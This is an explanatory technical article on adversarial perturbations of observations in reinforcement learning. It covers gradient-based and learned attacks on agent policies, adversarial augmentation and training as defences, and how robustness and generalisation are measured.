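# Adversarial perturbations of observations as data augmentation in reinforcement learning: robustness, generalisation, budget and cost

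## What does it mean to train an agent on adversarially perturbed observations?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At every step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, and in most current systems a neural network turns that observation into an action. Like image classifiers, these networks are vulnerable to very small input changes chosen to exploit them, which can lead the agent to take a bad action. Adversarial augmentation tries to remove this weakness through training. The designer takes observations the agent has already collected, computes the small change to each that harms the agent most, and adds the altered copies to the training data. Some researchers do this to protect agents from attackers who tamper with sensors. Others hope it will more broadly improve how agents perform in conditions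 absent from their training.

### The walker and its critic

For example, in the standard test problem Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. MO-Gymnasium's documentation page *MO-Walker2D*, which covers a variant of the problem, lists 17 values in the observation: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and nine velocities, including the forward speed. The agent's action is six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints. In Gym, an older software library of such problems, the reward at each step is a bonus for staying upright plus the robot's speed along the track, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared actions. In Gymnasium, Gym's successor, an episode lasts 1000 steps by default and ends sooner if the robot falls. A torso tilt of more than one radian counts as a fall.

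The policy π maps an observation to an action or to a probability for each action. The return is the total reward over an episode. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version, Σ γᵗ rₜ, with γ slightly below 1, so that early rewards count more than later ones. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

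Nobody knows these values exactly, so a network called the critic learns to estimate them from stored records of the form (observation, action, reward, next observation). Training moves its estimate for the first observation towards a target, which is the recorded reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next observation. The recorded reward therefore serves as a label does in image classification. Actor-critic methods use the critic's estimates to train a separate policy network to favour some actions over others. A deep Q-network, or DQN, has no separate policy and takes the action with the highest estimated Q.

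### A false reading of an unchanged world

Suppose the walker is in state s. An adversary adds a perturbation d, and the agent receives s + d and picks its action from π(a | s + d). The simulator then computes the reward and the next state from the true s and the action. A perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits the size of d, usually through the L-infinity bound ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no single reading may change by more than ε. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this setup as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.) Many papers therefore refer to perturbed states, although the adversary changes only the observation.

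A perturbed observation does harm only by changing the agent's action. If the policy chooses the same action at s + d as at s, the perturbation does no harm. If the torso leans forward while the false reading shows it upright, the agent applies torques that suit an upright body, the lean grows, and the next step starts from a worse true state.

Sensor noise also produces false readings, but they are not chosen to harm the agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a walker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and measured a mean return of 4619.5 without perturbation. Random perturbations of the normalised readings, with a budget of 0.05, left the return at 4480.0, while the strongest attack at the same budget cut it to 913.7. Tests with noise alone would have missed this weakness. The standard model of imperfect sensing also gives each false reading a fixed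 probability, so it cannot describe an adversary who picks the worst reading every time.

A third kind of disturbance changes the dynamics. If a robot's leg is heavier or the floor is slippery, its sensor readings stay correct, but the same action leads to a different next state. Much of the literature on "robust reinforcement learning" concerns this problem, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing it with robustness to perturbed observations. Training against an opponent who pushes the robot, or who alters its actions before they reach the motors, also changes the robot's actual next state.

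Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy problem with three states that shows how far an adversary can change the task. The policy that is best without perturbation earns nothing once the adversary can make one state look like another, because it then always chooses actions suited to the wrong state. A policy that acts at random ignores its observations, so the adversary can't affect it, and it earns more than zero. They also prove that, among policies that depend only on the current observation, a best policy against the strongest adversary does not always exist, because raising the value of one state can require lowering the value of another.

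### The attacks of 2017

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) exposed the vulnerability in game-playing agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms, then perturbed every image the agents received, using a single gradient of the network to find the direction of the change. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and DQN agents were the most susceptible.

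A change of 0.001 is smaller than the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004, so the attacked picture would be identical to the original if saved as a normal image file. An attacker working at this scale would have to alter the numbers after digitisation, since paint or light in front of the camera could not produce so fine a change. Huang and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on a separately trained agent still lowered the victim's return, though by less than those computed on the victim's own network.

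In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017), working independently, compared gradient-based perturbations with noise on Pong. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did the agent little harm, but noise of 0.05 harmed it severely. Gradient-based perturbations succeeded at far lower levels, with 0.001 among the settings tested. Perturbing about 120 frames per episode, chosen because the critic's estimate was high, did much more damage than perturbing about 125 frames spaced evenly through the game. The chosen frames occur when the agent is close to scoring, and they have no counterpart in supervised image classification.

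Huang and colleagues suggested early on that perturbed examples be added to training as a defence. Kos and Song tried this, and in preliminary experiments the retrained agents withstood the same kind of attack, even at magnitudes they had not trained on. Kos and Song cautioned that other attack methods might still succeed.

### What augmentation assumes

Data augmentation creates extra training examples by altering the ones already collected. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, applied it to reinforcement learning without changing the underlying algorithms. For images, they used random crops, such as an 84 × 84 pixel patch from a 100 × 100 frame, along with colour changes, rotations and other transformations. For sensor vectors like the walker's, they added random noise or multiplied the readings by a random factor.

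The alteration changes only the observation, not the rest of the record. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states that this is safe if, for an altered observation τ(o) and any action a, Q(τ(o), a) equals Q(o, a), and the value function and the policy also give the same outputs for τ(o) as for o. This label-preservation assumption means that the recorded action and reward must still suit the altered observation. Crops satisfy it in most robot-control tasks because the robot stands near the centre of the frame and the crop removes only background. Flips may violate it because a mirrored image of a bend in the road requires the opposite turn of the wheel, while the record still contains the original turn.

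Adversarial augmentation works the same way but chooses the alteration differently. Ma and colleagues describe an early version that searches for a nearby observation at which the agent's learning objective is worse, then stores it with the original action and reward. Adversarial training is a broader term for any training with worst-case perturbations. In some forms of it, an attacker perturbs observations while the agent is acting, so the recorded action is the agent's response to a perturbed observation. In augmentation, the observation is perturbed only after the agent has chosen its action based on the original.

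The label-preservation assumption can fail for the walker's velocities. Suppose the robot moves forward at 2.0 and earns a forward reward of about 2.0, and the augmentation raises the speed reading to 2.5 but keeps the reward. A walker that really moves at 2.5 earns about 2.5, so the critic is trained on two different labels for the same input, and its estimate ends up between them. Cropping an image avoids this conflict. The robot's posture remains visible, and the difference between successive frames still shows its speed because Laskin and colleagues apply the same crop to every frame in a stack.

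In the perturbed-observation setting, the recorded reward is still correct, because the altered vector is a misreading of the original state, in which the true speed was 2.0. But the agent cannot distinguish a false reading of 2.5 from a genuine one, so it will apply whatever it learns from the first to the second. How much this matters depends on the size of the perturbation.

In an extreme case, Laskin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every position and velocity of Hopper, a one-legged robot similar to the walker, and the return fell from 2020.6 to 19.0. On the walker's torso angle, noise of that size would make an upright robot look fallen in about one reading out of three. Multiplying all of Hopper's readings by one common random factor gave a return of 2149.1. With four runs per setting and standard deviations in the hundreds, that small gain may be chance,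 but the drop under noise is too large to dismiss. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that scaling preserves the signs and relative sizes of the readings. In some settings the factor went as low as 0.6 and as high as 1.4, which could make a speed reading wrong by 40%, so an augmentation can evidently be harmless without preserving labels exactly.

In *S4RL*, Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg (2021) compared seven ways of altering robot sensor vectors, including an adversarial one. They assumed only that the altered vector describes a physically possible state with roughly the same reward as the original. Corrado and Hanna (2023) set a stricter standard in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, where an augmented record is valid only if it could occur under the true dynamics and carries the true reward.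 Moving an agent to another spot on a map meets that standard if the next position and reward are adjusted to fit. Cropped images fail it because the simulator would never produce them, yet they work well as augmentation. For images, then, the alteration must leave the agent able to recover the state from what it sees.

Keeping the reward correct remains a practical problem. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists it among the challenges of augmenting a robot's experience when the only reward is for success at the last step and the designer has no formula for that reward. Its method starts from the final step of the recording, so that the success or failure there does not change.

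### Four outcomes under two names

Researchers describe the benefits of all this as "robustness" or "generalisation", and between them the two words cover at least four measurements.

Attacked return is the total reward the agent earns while an attacker perturbs its observations within the budget. It is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, because a high attacked return can reflect a weak attacker. The PPO walker earned 4619.5 with no attack, 4589.3 under an attack guided by its own critic, and 913.7 under an attack that used a specially trained critic.

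Clean return in the training environment is the return the agent earns there when its observations are not perturbed. Even this is sometimes called generalisation. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines "base generalization" as the difference in return between two policies in the same environment after equal amounts of training. The idea is that an agent never visits every state during training, so it has to extend what it learned to the rest.

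Most readers would take "generalisation" to mean clean return in unseen levels or dynamics, such as a game map the agent has not played or a walker with a heavier leg. Ma and colleagues measure a generalisation gap, the return in training conditions minus the return in test conditions. The test return is more informative, because the gap can shrink when the agent gets worse in training. Augmentation can also help on some kinds of unseen level and not others. On unseen levels of the game BigFish, random crops raised the score of Laskin and colleagues' agents from 1.9 to 5.4 after training on 100 levels. In Jumper, where the layout of the map changes, crops made little difference (5.2 without and 5.1 with).

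The fourth is return under natural changes to the input, such as brightness, blur, rotation or a joint sensor that has slipped by a degree. Nobody has optimised these changes against the agent. They can be much larger than any attacker's budget and still do less harm per unit of change.

A gain in one of these does not imply a gain in another. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' defence, the walker's return under the strongest attack rose from 913.7 to 2076.1, while its clean return fell from 4619.5 to 4486.6. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) reports a less visible trade-off in Atari agents. The smallest perturbations that succeed against adversarially trained agents lie more in the low spatial frequencies, meaning broad, smooth variations across the image, than those that succeed against ordinary agents. Adversarial training had made the agents more sensitive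 to such variations. A shift in lighting is also broad and smooth, but the experiment gives only indirect evidence about natural changes because its perturbations were computed against the agents.

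## How is the worst-case direction computed through the agent's network?

A neural network learns through gradients. The training program measures an error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects it, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack on observations keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the input to find how each sensor reading or pixel affects the error. The attacker then shifts these inputs in the direction that harms the agent most.

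### One gradient and one step

The attacker starts by choosing an objective J(x), a number computed from the network's outputs at observation x that is meant to rise as the agent does worse. In the attacks Huang and colleagues ran on Atari agents, J(x) was −log π(a*|x), where a* is the action the policy favours at the true observation s. This number rises as the policy gives a* less probability. Backpropagation then yields the gradient g = ∇J(s), which has one entry per input dimension. For a small perturbation d,

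J(s + d) ≈ J(s) + g·d

so the attacker wants the d within the budget that makes g·d largest.

Under an L-infinity budget, each reading can move by ε regardless of the others. The best choice therefore moves every reading by the full ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative:

d = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for image classifiers. An L2 budget limits the length of the whole change, and the best choice then points along the gradient itself:

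d = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The first formula moves a reading that barely affects J as far as the most influential one, while the second barely moves it. Korkmaz divides g by its p-norm for every norm, but this matches the best choice only for L2. With the L-infinity norm, it moves the most influential reading by the full ε and the others by less.

Papers also state L2 budgets in different ways. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the L2 formula above and chooses the length separately for each state. Huang and colleagues multiplied ε by √n, where n is the number of input dimensions, so that the perturbation has the same length as a change of ε in every entry. For the walker's 17 readings, the two conventions differ by a factor of about four.

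Huang and colleagues also tested an L1 budget, which limits the total size of all the changes to εn. Under this budget, the attacker changes the most influential pixels first, which on one Pong frame produced a fake ball below the real one. L1 attacks lowered returns the most at the same ε, but they also had the loosest limit. With these scalings, the L1 budget allows every perturbation that the L2 budget allows and more, and the L2 budget already includes every perturbation allowed under L-infinity.

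A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves the action the same, and the gradient is zero. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues used a softmax to convert the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack. The agent still chose the action with the highest Q-value.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions based on three sensor readings, s. The first action's score (logit) minus the second's is z = w·s, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), and the agent takes the first action whenever z is positive. At s = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4), z = 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the agent takes the first action.

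To lower z, the attacker reduces the first and third readings and raises the second. With ε = 0.05, the agent receives (0.05, 0.35, 0.35), so z = 0.1 − 0.35 + 0.175 = −0.075 and the agent takes the second action.

Suppose instead that we choose the sign of each 0.05 change at random, which gives eight equally likely combinations. The action flips if z falls by more than 0.1. Changing the first reading moves z up or down by 0.1, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.025. The action therefore flips only when the first reading falls and the second rises, whatever the third does, which happens in 2 of the 8 combinations.

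The flip also depends on the agent always taking the higher-scoring action. If it sampled its action from a softmax over the two scores, the attack would only lower the probability of the first action from 0.525 to 0.481.

### Why random noise falls further behind in high dimensions

For a linear score, the largest possible shift under an L-infinity budget of ε is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If each input instead moves by ε with a random sign, the typical shift, measured by its standard deviation, is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the example, these are 0.175 and about 0.115. If n inputs have equal influence, the largest shift grows in proportion to n and the typical shift in proportion to √n, because random contributions mostly cancel.

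The ratio between them is then √n, which is about 4 for 17 readings and 168 for the Atari agents of Huang and colleagues, whose input was four frames of 84 × 84 pixels. But the ratio grows with the number of inputs only if influence is spread across many of them, and it stays close to 1 if one reading has nearly all the influence. Under an L2 budget the ratio is about √n for any weights, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient.

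Huang and colleagues note that deep networks, though nonlinear, often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions, which would explain why a single step works so well.

### Several smaller steps

Where the network curves, the gradient at s may be a poor guide to what happens at distance ε. A multi-step attack takes a short step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

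xᵏ⁺¹ = Proj[xᵏ + α · sign(∇J(xᵏ))], starting from x⁰ = s

The projection, Proj, brings the result back within the budget. For L-infinity, it resets any reading that has moved by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. For L2, it shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that. The L2 step also usually follows the normalised gradient instead of its sign. This method is called projected gradient descent, or ascent when the attacker is maximising.

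Repeating the step doesn't help in the worked example, because the gradient is the same everywhere and all the steps lead to the same corner of the budget. In a deep network, repeated steps can find perturbations that a single step misses, but each step requires computing another gradient. Korkmaz also describes a version with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. None of these searches is certain to find the worst point within the budget.

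### What the attacker maximises

Huang and colleagues' objective assumes that the agent's favoured action, a*, is the right one. It ignores how much a mistake reduces the agent's return, so replacing a* with an equally good action counts as success. With more than two actions, it also doesn't specify which action replaces a*.

A second objective, which requires no critic, is the divergence between the action probabilities before and after the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues call their version the maximal action difference attack. For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution of fixed spread, the attack maximises the squared distance between the average actions at s and x, scaled by the spread.

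The divergence is zero at x = s and can't be negative, so s is its minimum and the gradient there is zero. An attack that starts at s therefore never moves. In the worked example, the divergence is roughly (w·d)²/8, so starting from a random d with w·d ≠ 0 gives a nonzero gradient. But the random start also determines the attack's direction. If it raises z, the attack keeps raising it to 0.275 and strengthens the agent's preference for the action it was already going to take. The divergence is about 0.0038 in either direction, so the objective doesn't distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one.

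Zhang and colleagues escape the zero gradient with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report an error in the original code that made this noise too weak when the steps were small. Training usually starts with a tiny perturbation budget and raises it gradually, so the search barely left its starting point in the early stages. Most later codebases built on the same code and inherited the error, so agents trained with them probably faced weaker perturbations than the papers describe.

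Andam and colleagues also tried power iteration, which computes the gradient at a tiny random offset from s and then takes the full step in the direction of the gradient's sign. One iteration estimated the largest divergence better than ten steps of SGLD. In one of their attacks, Schott and colleagues instead avoid the zero gradient by aiming at a random target action very close to the current one. This picks a direction the policy is sensitive to, but again not necessarily a harmful one.

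Zhang and colleagues prove that the most value an agent can lose to any attacker is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance, a divergence between 0 and 1 that measures how far the action probabilities can shift within the budget. A small distance therefore guarantees little harm, but a large distance does not imply large harm. The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward, yet no agent can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01.

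### Using the critic to measure harm

To target reward directly, the attacker needs an estimate of how good each action is. If the agent's critic estimates Q, the attacker can search for the observation x that minimises Q(s, π(x)). The gradient is the product of the critic's gradient, which shows which change in the walker's torques would lose the most reward, and the policy's gradient, which shows which readings to alter to produce that change. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* notes that early adversarial training typically used critic gradients.

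The first argument of Q must stay at the true state s, because the robot is still in that state. Pattanaik and colleagues earlier used Q(x, π(x)), which also rewards the attacker for finding an x that merely looks like a bad state. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version, Q(s, π(x)), more successful, and Schott and colleagues also keep the critic's observation fixed while differentiating.

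This attack depends on the quality of the critic. If the critic has learned poorly, or if its estimates jump with tiny changes in the action, its gradient may point in a useless direction. The attack may then do little damage because the critic is bad, even if the agent is not robust.

The critic attack is harder to apply to PPO, because PPO's critic estimates only V(s) and so has no gradient with respect to the action. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack by searching for the perturbed observation x with the lowest V(x). This finds an observation that resembles a bad state, but the action the agent takes in response may do little damage in the true state.

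The Robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic, Q, for the frozen policy. The attacker records the agent's behaviour and fits Q to the recorded rewards. A penalty keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, so that its gradient reflects real differences between actions. The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents under each attack, with L-infinity budgets on normalised readings.

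| Problem (budget) | No attack | Random noise | Lowest V(x) | Action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3167.6 | 2915.2 | 1799.0 | 1505.2 | 779.4 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4619.5 | 4480.0 | 4589.3 | 4469.1 | 913.7 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 5270.6 | 5648.3 | 5494.7 | 1140.3 | 1036.0 |

On Walker2d and Humanoid, searching for the lowest V(x) did no more damage than random noise. The action-difference attack severely damaged the Humanoid agent's performance but barely affected the Walker2d agent's. Such uneven results might be expected, because the attack's objective ignores the consequences of the changed actions. Only Robust Sarsa worked on all three tasks.

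### Attacking the training loss

Korkmaz describes attacks that use the gradient of the agent's training loss. For a DQN, this loss is the square of the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the gap between the training target and the current estimate.

If the target stays fixed, the gradient of δ² with respect to the observation is −2δ times the gradient of Q(s, a). The attack therefore lowers the estimated value of the recorded action when δ is positive and raises it when δ is negative. When δ is zero, the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Because the direction depends on the critic's current error and a single recorded reward, the perturbation can increase that error without changing what the agent does. This may make the attack useful for generating difficult training examples for a critic, but poor at finding the observation that most reduces the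 agent's return.

For policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, the corresponding quantity is A · log π(a|x), where a is the recorded action and the advantage A estimates how much better a is than the agent's average behaviour at s. An attacker who minimises this quantity makes good recorded actions less likely and bad ones more likely. Unlike Huang and colleagues' objective, this objective does not rely on the agent's favoured action being right.

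The weakness of the policy gradient as an attack is that it depends on the advantage estimate, which is noisy and comes partly from the critic. If the advantage has the wrong sign, the attack goes in the wrong direction, and if it is near zero, there is almost no gradient. The policy gradient also covers only the action the agent took. Mandlekar and colleagues used a one-step attack of this kind to train agents on a few simple problems, and Zhang and colleagues describe that attack as weak.

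### Harm that builds up over many steps

All these methods choose each perturbation separately. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such step-by-step attacks myopic, because they push the agent away from its best action now without planning where it will be later. The strongest adversary might do less harm at first to lead the agent into a state where it will lose more.

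The critic attack does look ahead to some extent, since Q includes future rewards. But an ordinary critic estimates those rewards as if every later observation will be correct. Zhang and colleagues give the equation for the value V̂ that remains when the strongest adversary acts at every step:

V̂(s) = min over allowed x of Σₐ π(a|x) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V̂(s′)]

Here p gives the probability of each next state and R the reward. If the ordinary value V(s′) replaces V̂(s′) on the right, the equation describes the critic attack with a perfect critic. The two values can differ greatly. A false reading that tips the walker slightly forward does little harm if the next readings are accurate, because the agent can recover, but if the next twenty readings hide the lean, the walker falls and the episode ends.

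For a fixed policy, this equation has the same form as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the perturbation in place of the action. A learned adversary solves this problem by trial and error. It observes the true state and outputs a perturbation, the agent acts on the altered observation, and the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward. In one design that Andam and colleagues implement, the adversary's network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each reading, and the program multiplies it by ε.

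The adversary needs no gradient from the agent, because it treats the agent and the simulator together as its environment. Over many episodes, it can learn to exploit delayed effects that a single gradient doesn't capture. The drawback is the size of the search, because the adversary must choose 17 numbers per step for the walker, 376 for Humanoid, and 28,224 for an Atari agent with four stacked frames.

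### Choosing an action instead of an image

Sun and colleagues reduce this search by using the fact that a false observation affects the outcome only by changing the agent's action. An adversary that shows x in place of s has the same effect as one that replaces the policy's action probabilities at s with those at x. In their method, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning decides how those probabilities should change. An "actor", which is not trained, then computes the perturbation from the gradient of the agent's network.

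An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director handles a few numbers instead of the thousands of pixels a direct adversary handles. For continuous control, Andam and colleagues describe the director as choosing a target action â. The gradient step then searches within the budget for the x that minimises ‖π(x) − â‖². For the walker, the director chooses 6 torques instead of 17 readings. In the worked example, the director would only choose whether to raise or lower z, and the sign formula would set all three readings.

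Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest adversaries pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction. The director therefore has to search only over directions and can leave the distance to the actor. The proof assumes that the actor reaches the limit exactly, but a gradient step through a deep network only approximates it. The method also requires access to the agent's weights, which a designer training their own agent has but an outside attacker may lack.

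A learned adversary can also fail because of how it was trained. Andam and colleagues attacked six differently trained agents with 432 settings of PA-AD and found little overlap between the settings that worked best against each agent. An agent may therefore look robust because the researcher used settings that suited a different agent.

Sun and colleagues reported that PA-AD outperformed earlier attacks in all the Atari and robot-control problems they tested. In a larger comparison on robot control, Andam and colleagues found that PA-AD was rarely the strongest attack. They tested six training methods on three problems, with 1296 PA-AD attackers per agent, 600 adversaries that perturbed the readings directly, and 432 versions of Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 10 of the 18 cases, the direct adversary in 7 and PA-AD in 1, although some of the margins were tiny. Observations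 in these problems are short vectors, so PA-AD's smaller search helps less than it would for images. Still, an attack that follows the gradient of a carefully trained critic often lowered the return more than adversaries that can, in theory, plan a whole episode.

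## Does training on perturbed observations protect agents from attack?

Training on perturbed observations usually raises the return an agent earns under attack, but the protection has tended to be smaller against stronger attacks than in the first tests. In a September 2026 comparison by Andam and colleagues, the most robust walker still lost more than half of the return it earned without an attack when it faced its strongest attacker. The training methods differ in how they produce the perturbed observations and in whether the agent acts on them or only sees them later in its training data.

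### Perturbed observations in the replay buffer

A DQN agent stores its past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. The simplest defence puts perturbed observations into that buffer. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tried this on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Once their agents were close to their best return, they began to perturb each frame with probability p, using the one-step sign method and changing each pixel by at most 0.004.

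With p at 0.2 or 0.4, the return fell and then recovered. With p at 0.8 or 1, it did not recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the buffer holds enough perturbed frames for the random batches to represent them. The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on clean frames, and better than the originals when the attacker perturbed every frame. But the gain was limited. Zhang and colleagues put it at a rise from −21 to −5 in Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21.

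Retraining does not always fail at high p. Kos and Song perturbed every frame while retraining their Pong agent, in one case by up to 0.005, and the agent regained good performance. Their agent used A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from fresh experience instead of a replay buffer. DQN may be harder to retrain this way, since Huang and colleagues had found it the easiest to attack of the three algorithms they tested.

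Wang and Liu (2025) offer a second explanation in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. They studied attackers who rearrange objects in a simulated kitchen before the episode starts, and pointed out that an agent that earns no reward under attack has nothing to learn from. They therefore use supervised learning to teach the agent to act in the altered kitchen roughly as it did in the original, and only then resume reinforcement learning. An agent that loses every point of Pong has a similar problem, because every action looks equally bad.

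These early tests used the same one-step attack for training and evaluation, so they show little about other attacks. Kos and Song also found that retraining on random noise gave some resistance to gradient-based perturbations, so the adversarial direction cannot account for all of the gain. They mapped which action the agent chose at points around a single frame and found that retraining had not smoothed the map. If anything, the regions of different actions had become more fragmented, so images that change the agent's action still lay close to the original frame.

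In both experiments the agent chose its actions from the perturbed frames, so neither tests the effect of perturbing only the stored copies. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its agent uses a variant of DQN to set inverters, batteries and other devices in a power network once an hour. The agent picks its action from the true observation s. With probability 0.5, the program replaces the next observation s′ with a perturbed copy x′ before storing the record. The perturbation comes from 20 gradient steps and alters only the voltage readings, by up to 0.1.

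The training target for Q(s, a) is then r + γ max Q(x′, a′). The perturbed observation x′ appears only in this target, so the loss never directly trains the Q-network on what to do when it receives x′. The target also values x′ as if the power network were really in that condition. It should instead use the value of the true state s′ under the action the agent chooses after observing x′. Early critic attacks that used Q(x, π(x)) made the same mistake.

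Chung and Zhang chose a multi-step attack for training because an agent that withstands it should also withstand weaker one-step attacks. On the undefended agent, however, the multi-step attack was stronger on only one of two measures. It caused more voltage violations (5437, against 3000 for the one-step attack and 650 with no attack), but the one-step attack lowered the reward further, from −7.11 to −23.34, compared with −19.96 for the multi-step attack.

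### Episodes played under attack

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, first train the agent normally, then continue training it on perturbed observations. At every step of this second phase, the program shifts the true observation by several random distances along a gradient and shows the agent the candidate that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. The agent acts on this false observation, so its training data increasingly consist of episodes that went badly.

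Their pseudocode doesn't specify whether the training record then contains the true observation or the false one. If it contains the true observation, the critic learns how much a bad action reduces the return in that state. Storing the false observation instead teaches the agent how to act when its observations are perturbed, as it must under attack.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested the retrained agents under changed physics, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole, but did not measure their return under attack. Zhang and colleagues later reported that this kind of training did not reliably help against strong attacks.

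The case for playing whole episodes under attack is that errors compound. Suppose a walker's lean grows by 10% per step if the agent does nothing, and the agent corrects it by 0.3 times the lean it reads. An attacker lowers every reading by 0.05, so an upright walker reads −0.05 and tips itself forward by 0.015. This lean would shrink by a fifth at each step if the attack stopped, but a continuing attack adds another 0.015 to what is left each time, and the lean settles at 0.075, five times the effect of a single false reading.

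By then the agent reads a lean of 0.025. The unattacked walker stands upright, so if the designer only adds perturbed copies to clean episodes, that reading always comes with a true lean of zero, and the data suggest that it needs no correction. In an attacked episode, the same reading comes with a true lean of 0.075, and the agent can learn to correct more strongly. Raising the correction from 0.3 to 0.6 times the reading would reduce the settled lean to 0.06.

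An attack also pushes a real walker into postures and speeds that never occur in clean episodes. Its network has not been trained on these states, and adding small perturbations to the clean data does not cover them.

### Swapping the observation after the action

Stored copies cause another problem for PPO and other policy-gradient algorithms. These algorithms average A · ∇log π(a|s) over the actions the agent took, where A is the advantage. The average is correct only if the agent drew those actions from the distribution in the formula. If the designer replaces s with a perturbed x after the agent has acted, the actions come from π(·|s) while the gradient is computed for π(·|x).

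Suppose that in some state the action "left" earns a reward of 1 and "right" earns 0. The agent picks left with probability 0.9 when it sees the true observation and 0.5 when it sees the perturbed one. The correct gradient for the score of left at the perturbed observation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the swap, the average gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the agent rarely tried right and has little evidence that it is worse. If the agent picked left 99% of the time when it saw the true observation, the swapped gradient would be about 0.01.

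The update in this example is too small but points the right way, because the example assumes that the critic is accurate. If both actions instead earn 1, the correct gradient is zero. But if the critic underestimates the agent's average return as 0.8, every recorded action looks better than expected. Since most of the recorded actions are left, the swapped update pushes the agent towards left at the perturbed observation. An overestimate pushes it away from left. These errors would cancel on average if the agent had sampled its actions using the perturbed observation.

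PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the recorded action's new probability to its old one. If the designer computes both at x, the ratio starts at 1 and the bias remains. If the designer keeps the old probability recorded at s, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for right and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for left, and these weights restore the correct gradient of 0.25. The estimate becomes noisier, since each rare action counts five times. The correction covers only one decision, because the agent acted on true readings for the rest of the episode.

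Episodes played under attack avoid this bias because the agent chose its actions from the perturbed observations. Q-learning also avoids it because it can learn an action's value regardless of which policy chose the action, but the recorded reward must still be valid for the altered observation.

### A penalty for changing the action

Zhang and colleagues get around the bias by giving the perturbed observation no reward at all. For each true observation s in a batch, the program looks for the x within the budget at which the policy's action probabilities differ most from those at s. It then adds a smoothness penalty to the usual loss:

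L = L_PPO + κ Σₛ maxₓ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, and κ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is based on the theorem that bounds how much an agent can lose in terms of the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2). A DQN agent has no action probabilities, so it uses a hinge loss instead, which stops falling once the originally favoured action leads the others by a set margin for every perturbation within the budget.

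There are two ways to estimate the maximum shift in the network's outputs. Gradient search finds an actual perturbation but may miss a worse one. Convex relaxation computes bounds on the outputs that hold for every input in the budget, but these may greatly overstate the possible shift. Andam and colleagues tracked both estimates during training and found a very large gap between them, which suggests that two agents trained with the "same" penalty can be penalised by quite different amounts if they use different methods.

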